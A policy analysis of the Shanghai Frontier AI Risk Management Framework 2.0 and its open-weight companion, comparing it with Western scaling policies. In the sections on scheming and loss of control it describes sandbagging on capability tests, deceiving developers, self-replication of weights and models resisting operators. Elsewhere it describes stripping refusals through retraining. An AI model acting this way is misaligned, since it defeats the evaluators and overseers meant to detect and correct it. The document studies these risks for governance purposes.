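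The yellow line should therefore warn of exploit writing. A developer might set it at the point where a model can turn a software flaw into a working exploit without expert help. The July 2025 assessment includes a test of roughly this ability, in which a model must analyse a vulnerability and produce a working exploit on its own. It also includes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a server and find hidden text. The exploit test is closer to the bottleneck, because capture-the-flag exercises are puzzles with a known solution, and a model can be good at them without being able to break into a real waterworks.

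Even a good test can make a model look safer than it is. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary tests, which grade a model's answers to questions, give only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, because an attacker may retrain it. This is another reason to set the yellow line somewhat below the level of skill that worries the developer.

The number of attempts matters too. A gang with a 0.27% chance of success at one waterworks has about a 74% chance of at least one success if it attacks 500 of them independently. A model that made attacks cheaper, but no more likely to succeed, could therefore still make the red-line outcome more likely, and a test of skill would not detect this.

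### Biology, persuasion and loss of control

The laboratory's tests treat practical skill as the bottleneck for biological threats. Someone with no training can find a published procedure but may not see why the experiment failed, though an experienced supervisor often would. One test therefore gives the model laboratory protocols and checks whether it can find the errors. According to the July 2025 assessment, a model that does this well could significantly lower the technical barriers to developing a biological weapon. Two further tests, one in biology and one in chemistry, cover dangerous knowledge and whether the model refuses to share it, but no test covers practical troubleshooting in chemistry.

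Counting refusals is hard to reconcile with the definition of C, which assumes no additional safeguards. If a model knows exactly how to make a nerve agent but refuses to explain it, an evaluator who regards refusal training as part of the model may see little danger. Another may put the same model over the yellow line because they regard the training as a safeguard that attackers can remove.

The red line on persuasion covers "large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation". The laboratory tests whether a model can change the opinions of people, or of other models standing in for people, through conversation, and counts a significant change as successful persuasion and manipulation. But a chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting or corrects a false belief about vaccines also changes opinions. Whether influence is harmful depends on what the person comes to believe and how the model persuaded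 them. Its scale depends on the deployment environment (E) and the threat source (T), since the same skill has very different effects in one customer's shopping app and in a million fake accounts. A test score can't establish harm or scale, so a high score can justify a warning but is weak evidence that a model is near the red line.

Loss of control is different because the model can be the threat source. In the self-replication test, an AI agent tries, without human supervision, to set up a working copy of itself on another machine, including its weights, code and the software it needs. If an agent could do this reliably in the outside world, switching off the original would not stop the copies. The laboratory's web page lists "capability and propensity" for this area, and both matter because an agent that could copy itself but never tries is less worrying than one that tries whenever it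 can.

The tests for scheming look for dishonesty under pressure and for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Sandbagging undermines the system of yellow lines because a model that sandbags on the exploit test, for example, gets a low score and the developer sees no reason for concern. IDAIS made deception a separate red line, covering systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other red lines.

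### When developers must do the analysis

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers do this analysis before development, before deployment and continuously after release.

The analysis before development covers choices that are hard to undo, such as the training data and the size of the model. For example, it is easy to leave texts on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, but much harder to remove that knowledge from a finished model. Before deployment, the developer tests the model and decides whether and how to release it. After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and applies the results to the design of the next one.

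Some changes call for a new analysis even if the developer has already tested the model. Tse and colleagues list new training data or methods, changes to the model's architecture, new tools or abilities to act as an agent, and a different form of release. If a company connects its chatbot to a system that runs code on remote servers, the model's weights stay the same, but its earlier test results on cyber offence become weak evidence of what the product can do.

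Small changes can also add up. If each new model is 20% riskier than the last and the company accepts every increase because it looks modest, the risk after five releases is about two and a half times the original. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of such trends, which in practice means comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor.

### What changed in Framework 2.0

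Framework 2.0 kept the six stages, the two kinds of line and the three zones, and the visible differences are in the list of domains. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 World AI Conference, Framework 1.0 set red lines and early-warning indicators for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and development, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion. For Framework 2.0, Tse and colleagues list cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

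The single heading of loss of control seems to replace three narrower areas. That is probably an improvement, since a future system might escape control without copying itself or doing AI research. The newer list omits collusion, which fits the laboratory's difficulty in grading it. The status of chemical risks is less clear, because Tse and colleagues leave them out of their main list but include "chemical safety risks" in a footnote on the same red lines.

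This comparison may exaggerate the change. The newsletter lists the same seven areas that the laboratory tested in July 2025, so the list may describe the tests as much as the framework. Neither account mentions a limit that became stricter or looser between the two versions. Tse and colleagues argue for lower limits, but only for open-weight models.

### Who draws the line, and would someone else draw it in the same place?

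The laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the red lines, but anyone applying them must still decide which scenarios to consider, which ability is the bottleneck and what test score counts as a warning. In the July 2025 assessment, the laboratory made all these choices itself, as a company that adopted the framework would do for its own models.

The companion gives evaluators little help in reaching the same answer. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across all the dimensions and advise against a separate test for each. This is partly sensible, since E, T and C are only meaningful together, as the waterworks example shows, but a holistic judgment is hard to repeat. Two careful evaluators could agree on every test score and still reach different verdicts because one thinks criminals are more competent than the other does.

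Vague wording adds to the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body of leading developers, describes a consensus threshold under which a model should cause concern if it significantly helps non-experts create biological threats, compared with other resources they could use. If a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 3%, one evaluator may call that a tripling and another a gain of two percentage points. The comparison also depends on whether the beginner's other resources are a library, a search engine or last year's best AI model.

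In the July 2025 assessment, the domain called "uncontrolled AI research and development" concerns a model that appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. An evaluator who went by the name alone could instead test whether a model can do AI research without supervision.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with almost the same title, sets thresholds more explicitly. A developer first states how much risk is tolerable, then derives measurable thresholds from that figure. For the waterworks, officials might tolerate a 10% chance per year of one successful attack and expect ten attempts a year. Each attempt can then have about a 1% chance of success. There is a 27% chance that all three steps other than the exploit succeed, so the gang's chance of writing an exploit must stay below about 3.7%.

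Evaluators can still disagree about the inputs, though the calculation shows where they disagree. If a second evaluator expects a hundred attempts per year, the limit falls to about 0.37%. That is below the gang's 1% success rate without AI, so no model could meet it. It is also hard to test whether a model meets the limit. If twenty volunteers each had a 3.7% chance of writing a working exploit with the model's help, all twenty would fail about 47% of the time, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the model was harmless. An evaluator would need hundreds of volunteers to tell 1% from 3.7% with any confidence.

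Brian Tse of Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which finds no stable scientific consensus behind the field's methods. Developers elsewhere also struggle with these methods. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded company policies on 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. A policy that combined every company's best practices would score only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, lower than in any other category.

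International efforts have not solved the problem either. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, where measurement and clear definitions were among the obstacles to shared red lines. The research agenda *AI Red Lines* treats merging the major companies' thresholds into a common minimum as future work.

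The two organisations behind the framework measure risk differently. The laboratory sorts models into zones, whereas Concordia AI's monitoring platform uses "risk indices". In August 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that these indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". Readers cannot simply translate a threshold on an index into a threat scenario. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* similarly criticises developers' self-assessments for lacking standardisation and independent verification.

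A somewhat arbitrary line can still be useful if everyone measures the same way. Doctors could reasonably have set the limit for high blood pressure a little higher or lower, but two doctors with working equipment will get about the same reading from the same patient. At an IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Tse and scientists from the laboratory signed a statement calling for "verifiable" red lines, according to Concordia AI. To make the framework's lines verifiable, evaluators would have to publish their scenarios, assumed attackers and cut-off scores before testing. Otherwise, a second team could not repeat the work, and a model's zone might depend on who ran the tests.

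## Risk zones, and what they require when model weights are published

Risk evaluation is the fourth of the framework's six stages. In ordinary risk management, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, this means comparing the results of an analysis with criteria from the planning stage to see whether the risk is acceptable. Under the framework, the developer compares test results with the red and yellow lines, and the resulting zone determines what the developer has to do in the last two stages, mitigation and governance.

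### What each zone allows

The July 2025 assessment defines the three risk zones under Framework 1.0, and Tse and colleagues describe nearly the same zones in the open-weight companion to Framework 2.0.

| Zone | What the developer may do | What else the zone requires |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model as usual | Standard safety measures and continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Deploy the model under controls | Stronger safeguards and authorisation |
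| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Less risk, then a new evaluation |

Companies have little to decide when a model is in the green or red zone, but the yellow zone is harder. In July 2025, the laboratory placed most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion. A company with a yellow-zone model may go ahead, but only with stronger safeguards and what Tse and colleagues call "authorization". They do not say who gives it, though the most likely candidate is one of the company's own review boards.

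Crossing a red line leads to a pause rather than a permanent ban. The developer reduces the risk and evaluates the model again, and Tse and colleagues recommend repeating this until the risk is acceptable. It is less clear how much has to stop during the pause. The July 2025 assessment calls for suspending "development and/or deployment", so a company that took a model off the market but kept training it would arguably comply. Tse and colleagues write of "restrictions", which is weaker than suspension, though they may be summarising loosely. Whether training must stop matters most for loss of control, because a model that deceives its developers may be dangerous before it is deployed.

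The laboratory gives a model a separate zone for each kind of risk. Under the companion's rules, one red result is enough to stop a release, but there is no equivalent rule for several yellow results. Suppose a company accepts up to a 5% chance of disaster in each of four areas, and its model has a 4% chance in each. The model passes in all four areas, yet the chance of at least one disaster is about 15% if the four risks are independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this kind of overall judgement underdeveloped and finds little research on whether older methods of adding up risks work for frontier AI.

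### Mitigation when the developer runs the model

According to Tse and colleagues, Framework 2.0 relies, for yellow-zone models, on identity checks on users, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how customers deploy it. Banks use similar identity checks, called "know your customer", to catch money launderers.

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write code for breaking into a pump controller. The company can use the identity check to see whether the customer is a security firm that tests waterworks or a stranger with a day-old account. A filter can block the request or the answer. If the customer rewords the request fifty times, staff who monitor usage can notice the pattern and close the account. Each of these safeguards can fail, but an attacker has to get past all three, and the company can tighten any of them the same day. As a last resort, it can withdraw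 the model.

All of this happens on computers that the company controls. The customer sends requests and receives answers but never holds the model itself.

### Governance, and how firmly the duties are worded

According to Tse and colleagues, governance in Framework 2.0 centres on the developer's own risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability. These arrangements probably matter most for yellow-zone models, because somebody has to approve the release and the team that built the model has an obvious interest in the decision.

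The companion adds duties on testing, disclosure and emergencies. Some have much firmer wording than others.

| Duty | How the companion words it |
|---|---|
| Risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability | Necessary, but not sufficient for open weights |
| Documentation and monitoring after release, even for green models | A requirement |
| Testing the model after hostile retraining | Something developers "should" treat as a necessary step |
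| New tests after a material change to the model | A recommendation |
| Disclosing how the developer monitors the model's reasoning | A recommendation |
| Full access for auditors before release | A practice that "can help" |
| Emergency response plans | Other people's proposal, which the companion cites |

Even the framework's requirements are voluntary. In the EU, by contrast, Tse and colleagues note that providers of the riskiest open general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and intrusion.

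The duty to disclose monitoring exists because many models now reason at length before they answer. Tse and colleagues worry that a model could form a harmful plan in that reasoning while its answer looks harmless. They want the documentation to state whether the developer's monitors cover all the reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains.

The wording on emergency plans is the weakest, which is odd in a document about releases that nobody can undo. If a developer moves a published model into the red zone, Tse and colleagues say the response must come from the wider ecosystem. Presumably, hosting sites would take down copies and someone would warn likely targets, such as hospitals and waterworks. They could do this quickly only if they had agreed on it beforehand.

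### Chinese developers often publish their weights

The yellow-zone tools suit a company that sells access to a model on its own servers better than they suit many of China's leading developers, which publish their models' weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese laboratories started from Meta's open-weight Llama when they rushed to build their own language models, and that open-weight models quickly became central to the industry. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model, according to *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University.

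The Chinese government has mostly allowed developers to publish model weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 that officials in Beijing did not see an unacceptable risk in it. Officials also had reasons to favor open release, since free models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the growing official concern about open models, visible in the 2025 version of the TC260 framework, is a response to how many of them Chinese developers release.

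Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's identity checks, filters and monitoring no longer apply to people who run their own copy. A company that hosts a model can still publish the weights later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are published. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best American models on capability but far behind on safety.

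The only safeguards that stay with published weights are those the developer trained into them, and these are fragile. Attackers can often remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests with a little further training. Customers can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data eroded a model's safeguards, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records could make it less safe without knowing.

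### How the companion changes the test

Tse and colleagues keep the red and yellow lines of Framework 2.0 but change how a developer decides whether a model has reached them. It should judge the model by what an attacker could turn it into. Before release, the developer's testers retrain or edit a copy of the model to bring out and measure the most dangerous abilities they can. Researchers at OpenAI did this in 2025, adapting open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and comparing the results with other open and closed models. An outside auditor would need full access to the model's weights and internal states to run such tests.

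The "safety gap" is the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. It grows as models get larger, so Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate it before training, while they can still choose a smaller model or spend more on safety.

The companion sorts possible attackers into four groups: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with as much computing power and expertise as a model developer. A company that hosts a model can try to keep some of these groups out, but published weights are available to all four. Once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and republished it, an ordinary user can download the result without any skill. The largest models need expensive hardware to run, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced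 actors. However, the other groups could still gain access if one of those actors offered the altered model as a service.

For these reasons, the companion sets lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. A capability that is acceptable in a model behind filters may be unacceptable in one that anyone can alter.

#### Marginal risk

Developers should also consider marginal risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, defines this as how much risk a model adds beyond what is already available. If criminals can already get the same help cheaply elsewhere, another model that offers it does little extra harm. This is a fair point, and it keeps developers from treating every capable model as a new threat.

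Tse and colleagues decide how much testing a model needs by comparing it with the best closed models. Models that surpass those need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Models that match them need standard evaluations, and models well below them need only lighter measures. For misuse, however, what an attacker can obtain today is a better baseline than the best closed models, because criminals can use those models only through their developers' filters. An open model of equal ability therefore gives criminals more help than the closed one does, as the companion document's case for lower thresholds implies.

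That baseline rises with each open release, because the released model becomes part of what is "already available" when the next developer makes the comparison. A series of releases could therefore increase total risk substantially even if each one adds little. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects to one developer's approach to open release because it rests on "a moving target" and on internal rules without outside oversight. The article adds that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable evaluations. Tse and colleagues partly answer the objection by keeping fixed red lines and asking developers to review the cumulative trend.

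*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, is stricter. It says developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. Under that rule, a developer cannot justify opening a model by pointing out that a rival has already published something just as dangerous.

#### Staged release and earlier safeguards

The companion's zones concern how to publish a model. A developer may release a green model as a free download if the risk is acceptable even for versions deliberately modified to be more dangerous. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release. The developer might first give access to vetted researchers and auditors, then offer the model as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if later results allow it. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in roughly this way in August 2026. The developer suspends or postpones the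 release of a red model.

*Beyond the Binary* also argues for tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed. Staged release keeps some of the benefits of openness, especially outside scrutiny, and gives defenders time to prepare. But if nobody uses that time to repair software, the public gets the same dangerous model a few months later. One of the companion's options, a controlled download for approved users, also works only if none of them leaks their copy.

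Since safeguards around the model no longer work after publication, Tse and colleagues place much of the mitigation before training. They think the most durable defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because an attacker cannot reactivate knowledge the model never had. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted hostile retraining far better than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

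Filtering training data has limits, because a user can still give the model a dangerous document and ask for help with it, and researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities. Filtering probably also works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens without making the model much less useful, but attacking software takes much the same skill as repairing it, and many customers are paying for that skill.

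Other methods are further from being ready. "Unlearning", which is meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, often only hides it. Encryption that would let a model run only with permission has not yet worked at the scale of frontier models. Developers can put hidden marks in weights so that investigators can trace a copy to its source, but determined users can remove them.

After publication, much of the remaining control lies with the websites where people find and download models, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope. Tse and colleagues suggest that these sites and the companies that deploy the models take over identity checks and monitoring. But when someone alters a model and uploads the new version to these sites, the original restrictions on its use often disappear. No one has settled who is responsible if a third party modifies a model and causes harm with it. The European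 rules partly answer this by making anyone who changes a model significantly enough its legal provider.

### One model, hosted and downloaded

Suppose a company has built a model called Heron that is very good at finding and fixing flaws in software. The gang from the waterworks example wants to use it. As before, there is a 27% chance that the three steps other than writing an exploit will all succeed. The company sets the start of the yellow zone at a 2% chance of success per attack and the start of the red zone at 5%. All the numbers are invented.

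| What the gang uses | Exploit step | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| The best model already available for download | 4% | 1.1% |
| Hosted Heron with its safety training only | 12% | 3.2% |
| Hosted Heron with identity checks, filters and monitoring | 3% | 0.8% |
| A downloaded copy of Heron after hostile retraining | 30% | 8.1% |

The company first tests Heron as a hosted service with only its safety training as protection. The result is 3.2%, in the yellow zone. The company then adds identity checks, filters and monitoring, which lower the result to 0.8%, and its review board approves the release. The gang would now do better with the model it can already download, so the hosted service adds almost no marginal risk.

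The company then considers publishing Heron's weights. Downloaded copies would not have the filters and checks that run on its servers. When its testers retrain a copy as an attacker might, the chance of success at the exploit step rises to 30%, which makes the whole attack 8.1% likely to succeed. That is well into the red zone and about seven and a half times the gang's chance with models it can already download. Heron therefore fails as a download, even though the service that passed starts from the same weights.

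Without the retraining test, the company would have seen only the 3.2% and concluded that Heron was a yellow model, suitable for a gradual release that ended with a free download.

The Heron example also shows why capability thresholds can be lower without a stricter view of harm. The limit is a 5% chance of success whether the model is hosted or downloadable. A downloadable model reaches that limit once a retrained copy can write the exploit about 19% of the time, whereas the hosted Heron stays below it even though its underlying ability is 30%.

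The real difference may be larger, because the company can close the gang's account after a suspicious attempt, whereas a gang with its own copy can keep trying. If each attempt has an 8.1% chance of success, ten independent attempts give the gang a 57% chance of shutting down at least one waterworks.

But the 0.8% figure for the hosted service may be too optimistic. Tse and colleagues point out that some companies let customers retrain hosted models, which can also override safeguards, and that people have misused closed systems through their ordinary interfaces. A badly run service could be nearly as risky as a downloadable model, at least until its owner noticed the problem.

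### Leaving out loss of control and systemic risk

The companion covers only misuse and accidents as risks that openness makes worse. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave out loss of control and systemic risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes these worse than proprietary release does. They promise to add these risks if such evidence appears.

The companion keeps Framework 2.0's red line on loss of control, so a developer still must not publish a model that crosses it. But the companion does not explain how publishing weights changes the danger, so it gives no specific reason to lower that red line or to test for it differently.

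There is a case for the exclusion. Whether a model deceives its developers depends mostly on how they trained it, and publishing its weights will not by itself make it more deceptive. Publication may even help, since some research into how models work requires direct access to their weights. It would also be wrong to count speculative dangers against open models if closed models have them too.

But loss of control also covers what happens after something goes wrong, when there is "no clear path to regaining control" (the laboratory's web page *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*). If a hosted model starts to resist its operators, the company can switch it off for everybody. If thousands of operators have downloaded the model, they all have to learn of the problem and switch off their own copies. Tse and colleagues make nearly the same argument about accidents, noting that a repair to an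 open model reaches only those users who choose to install it.

Self-replication is another example, because publishing the weights removes what may be its hardest step. An agent that runs on a closed model must steal its own weights, which the developer will be guarding, before it can copy itself to another machine, while an agent that runs on an open model can download them.

Retraining raises a similar problem. The companion paper acknowledges that further training can destroy a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, but it gives no reason to think that the model's honesty or willingness to be switched off would survive any better.

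Tse and colleagues could reply that these are mechanisms, not evidence. But they are asking for evidence about an irreversible decision. If the first convincing case appears in 2028, revising the companion will do nothing about the weights that developers published in 2026 and 2027. The gap is also in an area where progress is slow. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety "stagnates".

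The exclusion is easier to defend for systemic risks, because open weights could plausibly make them either better or worse. The laboratory's page attributes these risks partly to the widespread deployment of AI, which open weights encourage. The companion also describes how one flaw in a popular open model could cause failures in many products at once, though it lists this under accidents. But a hosted model with hundreds of millions of users can also fail everywhere at once, and open weights keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

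### When the threshold depends on society

The companion adds societal resilience (R) to the environment, threat source and capability of E-T-C analysis. R is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Tse and colleagues' examples are public education about misinformation, better cybersecurity, and rules that make companies check orders for synthetic DNA. In their scheme, E, T and C determine how much risk a release creates, and R determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. The same model can therefore be above the threshold in one year and below it in another.

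The basic idea is sound. Suppose that two years after the company decides not to publish Heron, most waterworks have separated their pumps from the rest of the network, so the third step of the attack succeeds 10% of the time instead of 50%. The retrained copy's chance of success falls from 8.1% to 1.6%, which is in the green zone. The red line has not moved, because leaving a city without water is just as unacceptable as before. But causing that outcome now takes a more capable model, and it would be pointless to withhold Heron forever because of a weakness that engineers have fixed.

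Published weights reach every country at once, but Tse and colleagues write of "the receiving society" as though there were only one. If the waterworks in one country have separated their pumps and those in another have not, Heron is in the green zone in the first country and the red zone in the second on the day it is released.

A developer could use its own country's resilience, but then a company in a well-defended country could impose risks on people elsewhere who had no say. Using the average across countries would have a similar effect, since attackers look for weak targets. Using the least resilient country's level would protect everybody, but it might block nearly every powerful open model, including those that would help poorer countries most. The companion does not specify which to use. Its testing method is based on worst-case assumptions about attackers, which suggests that developers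 should also assume a fairly weak target.

Resilience is also hard to separate from the deployment environment. Disconnecting the pumps from the network could count under E, as part of the setting in which an attack takes place, or under R, as better cybersecurity. An evaluator who lowers the estimated risk to 1.6% because of this change, and then also accepts more risk because society has become more resilient, has counted the same improvement twice. Tse and colleagues give no unit for R that would make this mistake visible, and a company that wants to publish its model's weights has a reason to estimate resilience generously.

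They make a good argument that openness can increase resilience. Defenders can run an open model on their own computers, adapt it to their equipment and look for flaws without waiting for a foreign company's permission. A small water company that could never afford a security team might benefit greatly. But they acknowledge that the effect on overall risk depends on whether defenders adapt faster than models improve and attackers get hold of them. Upgrading every waterworks in a country takes years, and a gang needs to find only one that hasn't been upgraded.

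Resilience can also fall. If attackers later find a way across the gap between the network and the pumps, the danger from Heron goes back up to 8.1%. A company that hosts the model can respond by tightening its filters, but one that has published the weights can only warn the waterworks.

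## How closely the framework follows Western scaling policies

The framework's zones take effect only where a company chooses to use them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written similar rules for themselves, and the resemblance is obvious from the headings alone. The Shanghai framework is close to these Western policies in structure and less close in the thresholds it sets. It is hardly comparable as a commitment, because it was written for other people to follow.

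### The Western policies now in force

Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023 and has revised it often. On 2 December 2026, it still listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current (Anthropic, 2026). The core of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a table of thresholds, such as a model that can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon. For each threshold, the table gives Anthropic's own plan and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to publish Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk.

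OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still grading new models as High or Critical that November, according to safety documentation quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

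Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. It is built around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes a higher security standard but finds the new governance section thin.

The table sets these policies beside Framework 2.0 and its open-weight companion.

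| | Shanghai framework | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author and addressee | Laboratory and Concordia AI, for any developer | Itself, with advice for the industry | Itself | Itself |
| Risk domains | Cyber, biology, persuasion, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cyber, self-improvement | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, misalignment and AI research |
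| Kind of threshold | Outcomes, with warning indicators | Capability or usage | Capability | Capability |
| Required tests | Before development, before release and afterwards | No fixed tests; a reasoned case for safety | Automated tests, then closer study | Checks throughout a model's life |
| Security of weights | Stronger from the yellow line on | Present controls or better; more for the industry | Set controls from High on | Security levels tied to capability |
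| Condition for stopping | Red zone: suspend development, deployment or both | Depends partly on competitors | Critical: halt until safeguards are specified | Mitigation plan at a critical level |
| Outside review | Mostly internal; audits for the strongest open models | Outside review of Risk Reports | At OpenAI's discretion | "Where required or appropriate" |
| Binding force | None until a company adopts it | Voluntary promise | Voluntary promise | Voluntary promise |

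The Western policies are most specific about the security of model weights. The research organisation RAND grades defences against theft on a five-step scale. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly the fourth step, which should stop most operations by the world's best hacking organisations, but it commits to less in its own plan. The Shanghai framework's companion document has to cover developers who give their weights away, and this row of the table has little relevance to them.

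Outside review is changing quickly in practice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but the Preparedness Framework does not require it, so OpenAI could end it without violating the framework. Anthropic has a firmer plan for models that can automate AI research. Once it has such models, it says it will submit its Risk Reports to at least one expert and disinterested outside party.

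### Where the six stages come from

The names of the stages are older than frontier AI. ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risk in any field, divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation, followed by "treatment", which the Shanghai framework calls mitigation. China has its own edition of the standard, GB/T 24353, so drafters in Shanghai and Beijing could have taken these stages from there rather than from an American company's policy.

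Ordinary risk management has trouble with dangers that do not exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as the special difficulty of frontier frameworks, which have to prepare for capabilities that no model has shown. An AI developer has no record to study for a model it has not trained, whereas a dam operator can study a century of floods. Scaling policies deal with this by fixing thresholds and responses in advance, an idea that METR introduced in 2023. The Shanghai framework uses this idea in its stage on thresholds, and the rest of the framework resembles risk management in other industries.

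The framework's yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, also have a close Western precedent. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, planned "early warning evaluations" to give notice before a model reached a critical level. The term "threat source" in E-T-C analysis is standard in computer security, and the American standards institute NIST used it in its 2002 guide to risk assessment.

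The red lines come from a different source, the IDAIS statement agreed at a meeting of scientists in Beijing in March 2024. It said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. Framework 1.0 includes everything on that list except power-seeking, which it doesn't mention by name, and adds persuasion and collusion. Chinese and Western scientists wrote the statement together, so it can't be credited to either side alone.

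METR's (2025) sample framework for an imaginary developer, a Western template published soon after Framework 1.0, has nearly the same stages. It draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and goes from risk identification to risk analysis and then to a decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The EU issued the final code in July 2025, the month Framework 1.0 appeared, so neither final text is likely to have shaped the other. But drafts of the code had been public for months, and the people who work on such documents know each other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, from February 2026, has authors from Concordia AI and from SaferAI, a French non-profit that brings methods from other safety-critical industries to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a memo on how company policies relate to formal standards, has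 23 authors, including SaferAI's Simeon Campos. Both papers are evidence of a shared circle, but because they came out after Framework 1.0, they are only weak evidence about who influenced whom in early 2025.

### SaferAI's framework of nearly the same name

Campos and colleagues at SaferAI published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in February 2025, five months before the Shanghai document. The SaferAI framework has four components: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The Shanghai framework doesn't add much to these. It has six stages because it makes thresholds, analysis and evaluation separate stages, and it renames risk treatment.

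Someone at Concordia AI had probably read the SaferAI paper, but the matching structure is weak evidence of copying. Both groups used the vocabulary of ISO 31000, and anyone who arranges a frontier safety policy under those headings will end up with roughly this list. A shared unusual detail would be stronger evidence, but the two frameworks differ in their details.

SaferAI asks for a more quantitative approach, in which a developer pairs each measure of danger with a measure of control, so that the model's test results determine how strong its safeguards must be. In the waterworks example, a gang using a model that was good at writing exploits had a 13.5% chance of success. If officials tolerate a 1% chance, the safeguards have to stop about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the developer has to show by testing that they do. In the Shanghai framework, a model in the yellow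 zone needs "stronger" safeguards, but the developer can't tell from the zone how much stronger they must be or how to find out whether they are strong enough.

The two frameworks agree on timing. SaferAI wants developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when a delay is least disruptive, and the Shanghai framework's companion document calls for analysis before development starts. Zhou's principle also calls for building safety in from the beginning, an idea SaferAI reached from ordinary engineering practice.

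### Similar headings, different thresholds

The Shanghai framework rules out outcomes and the Western companies watch for capabilities, but the contrast is smaller than the table suggests. OpenAI chose the capabilities it tracks by working backwards from severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer using the Shanghai framework also has to work back from an outcome to something it can test. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, so in E-T-C terms it includes the deployment environment as well as capability.

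The more important difference is how precisely the thresholds describe the dangerous ability. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cyber if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Evaluators will disagree about "many" and "hardened", but they know roughly what to test. The laboratory's exploit test would give early warning of such a model, but passing it would fall far short of meeting OpenAI's definition.

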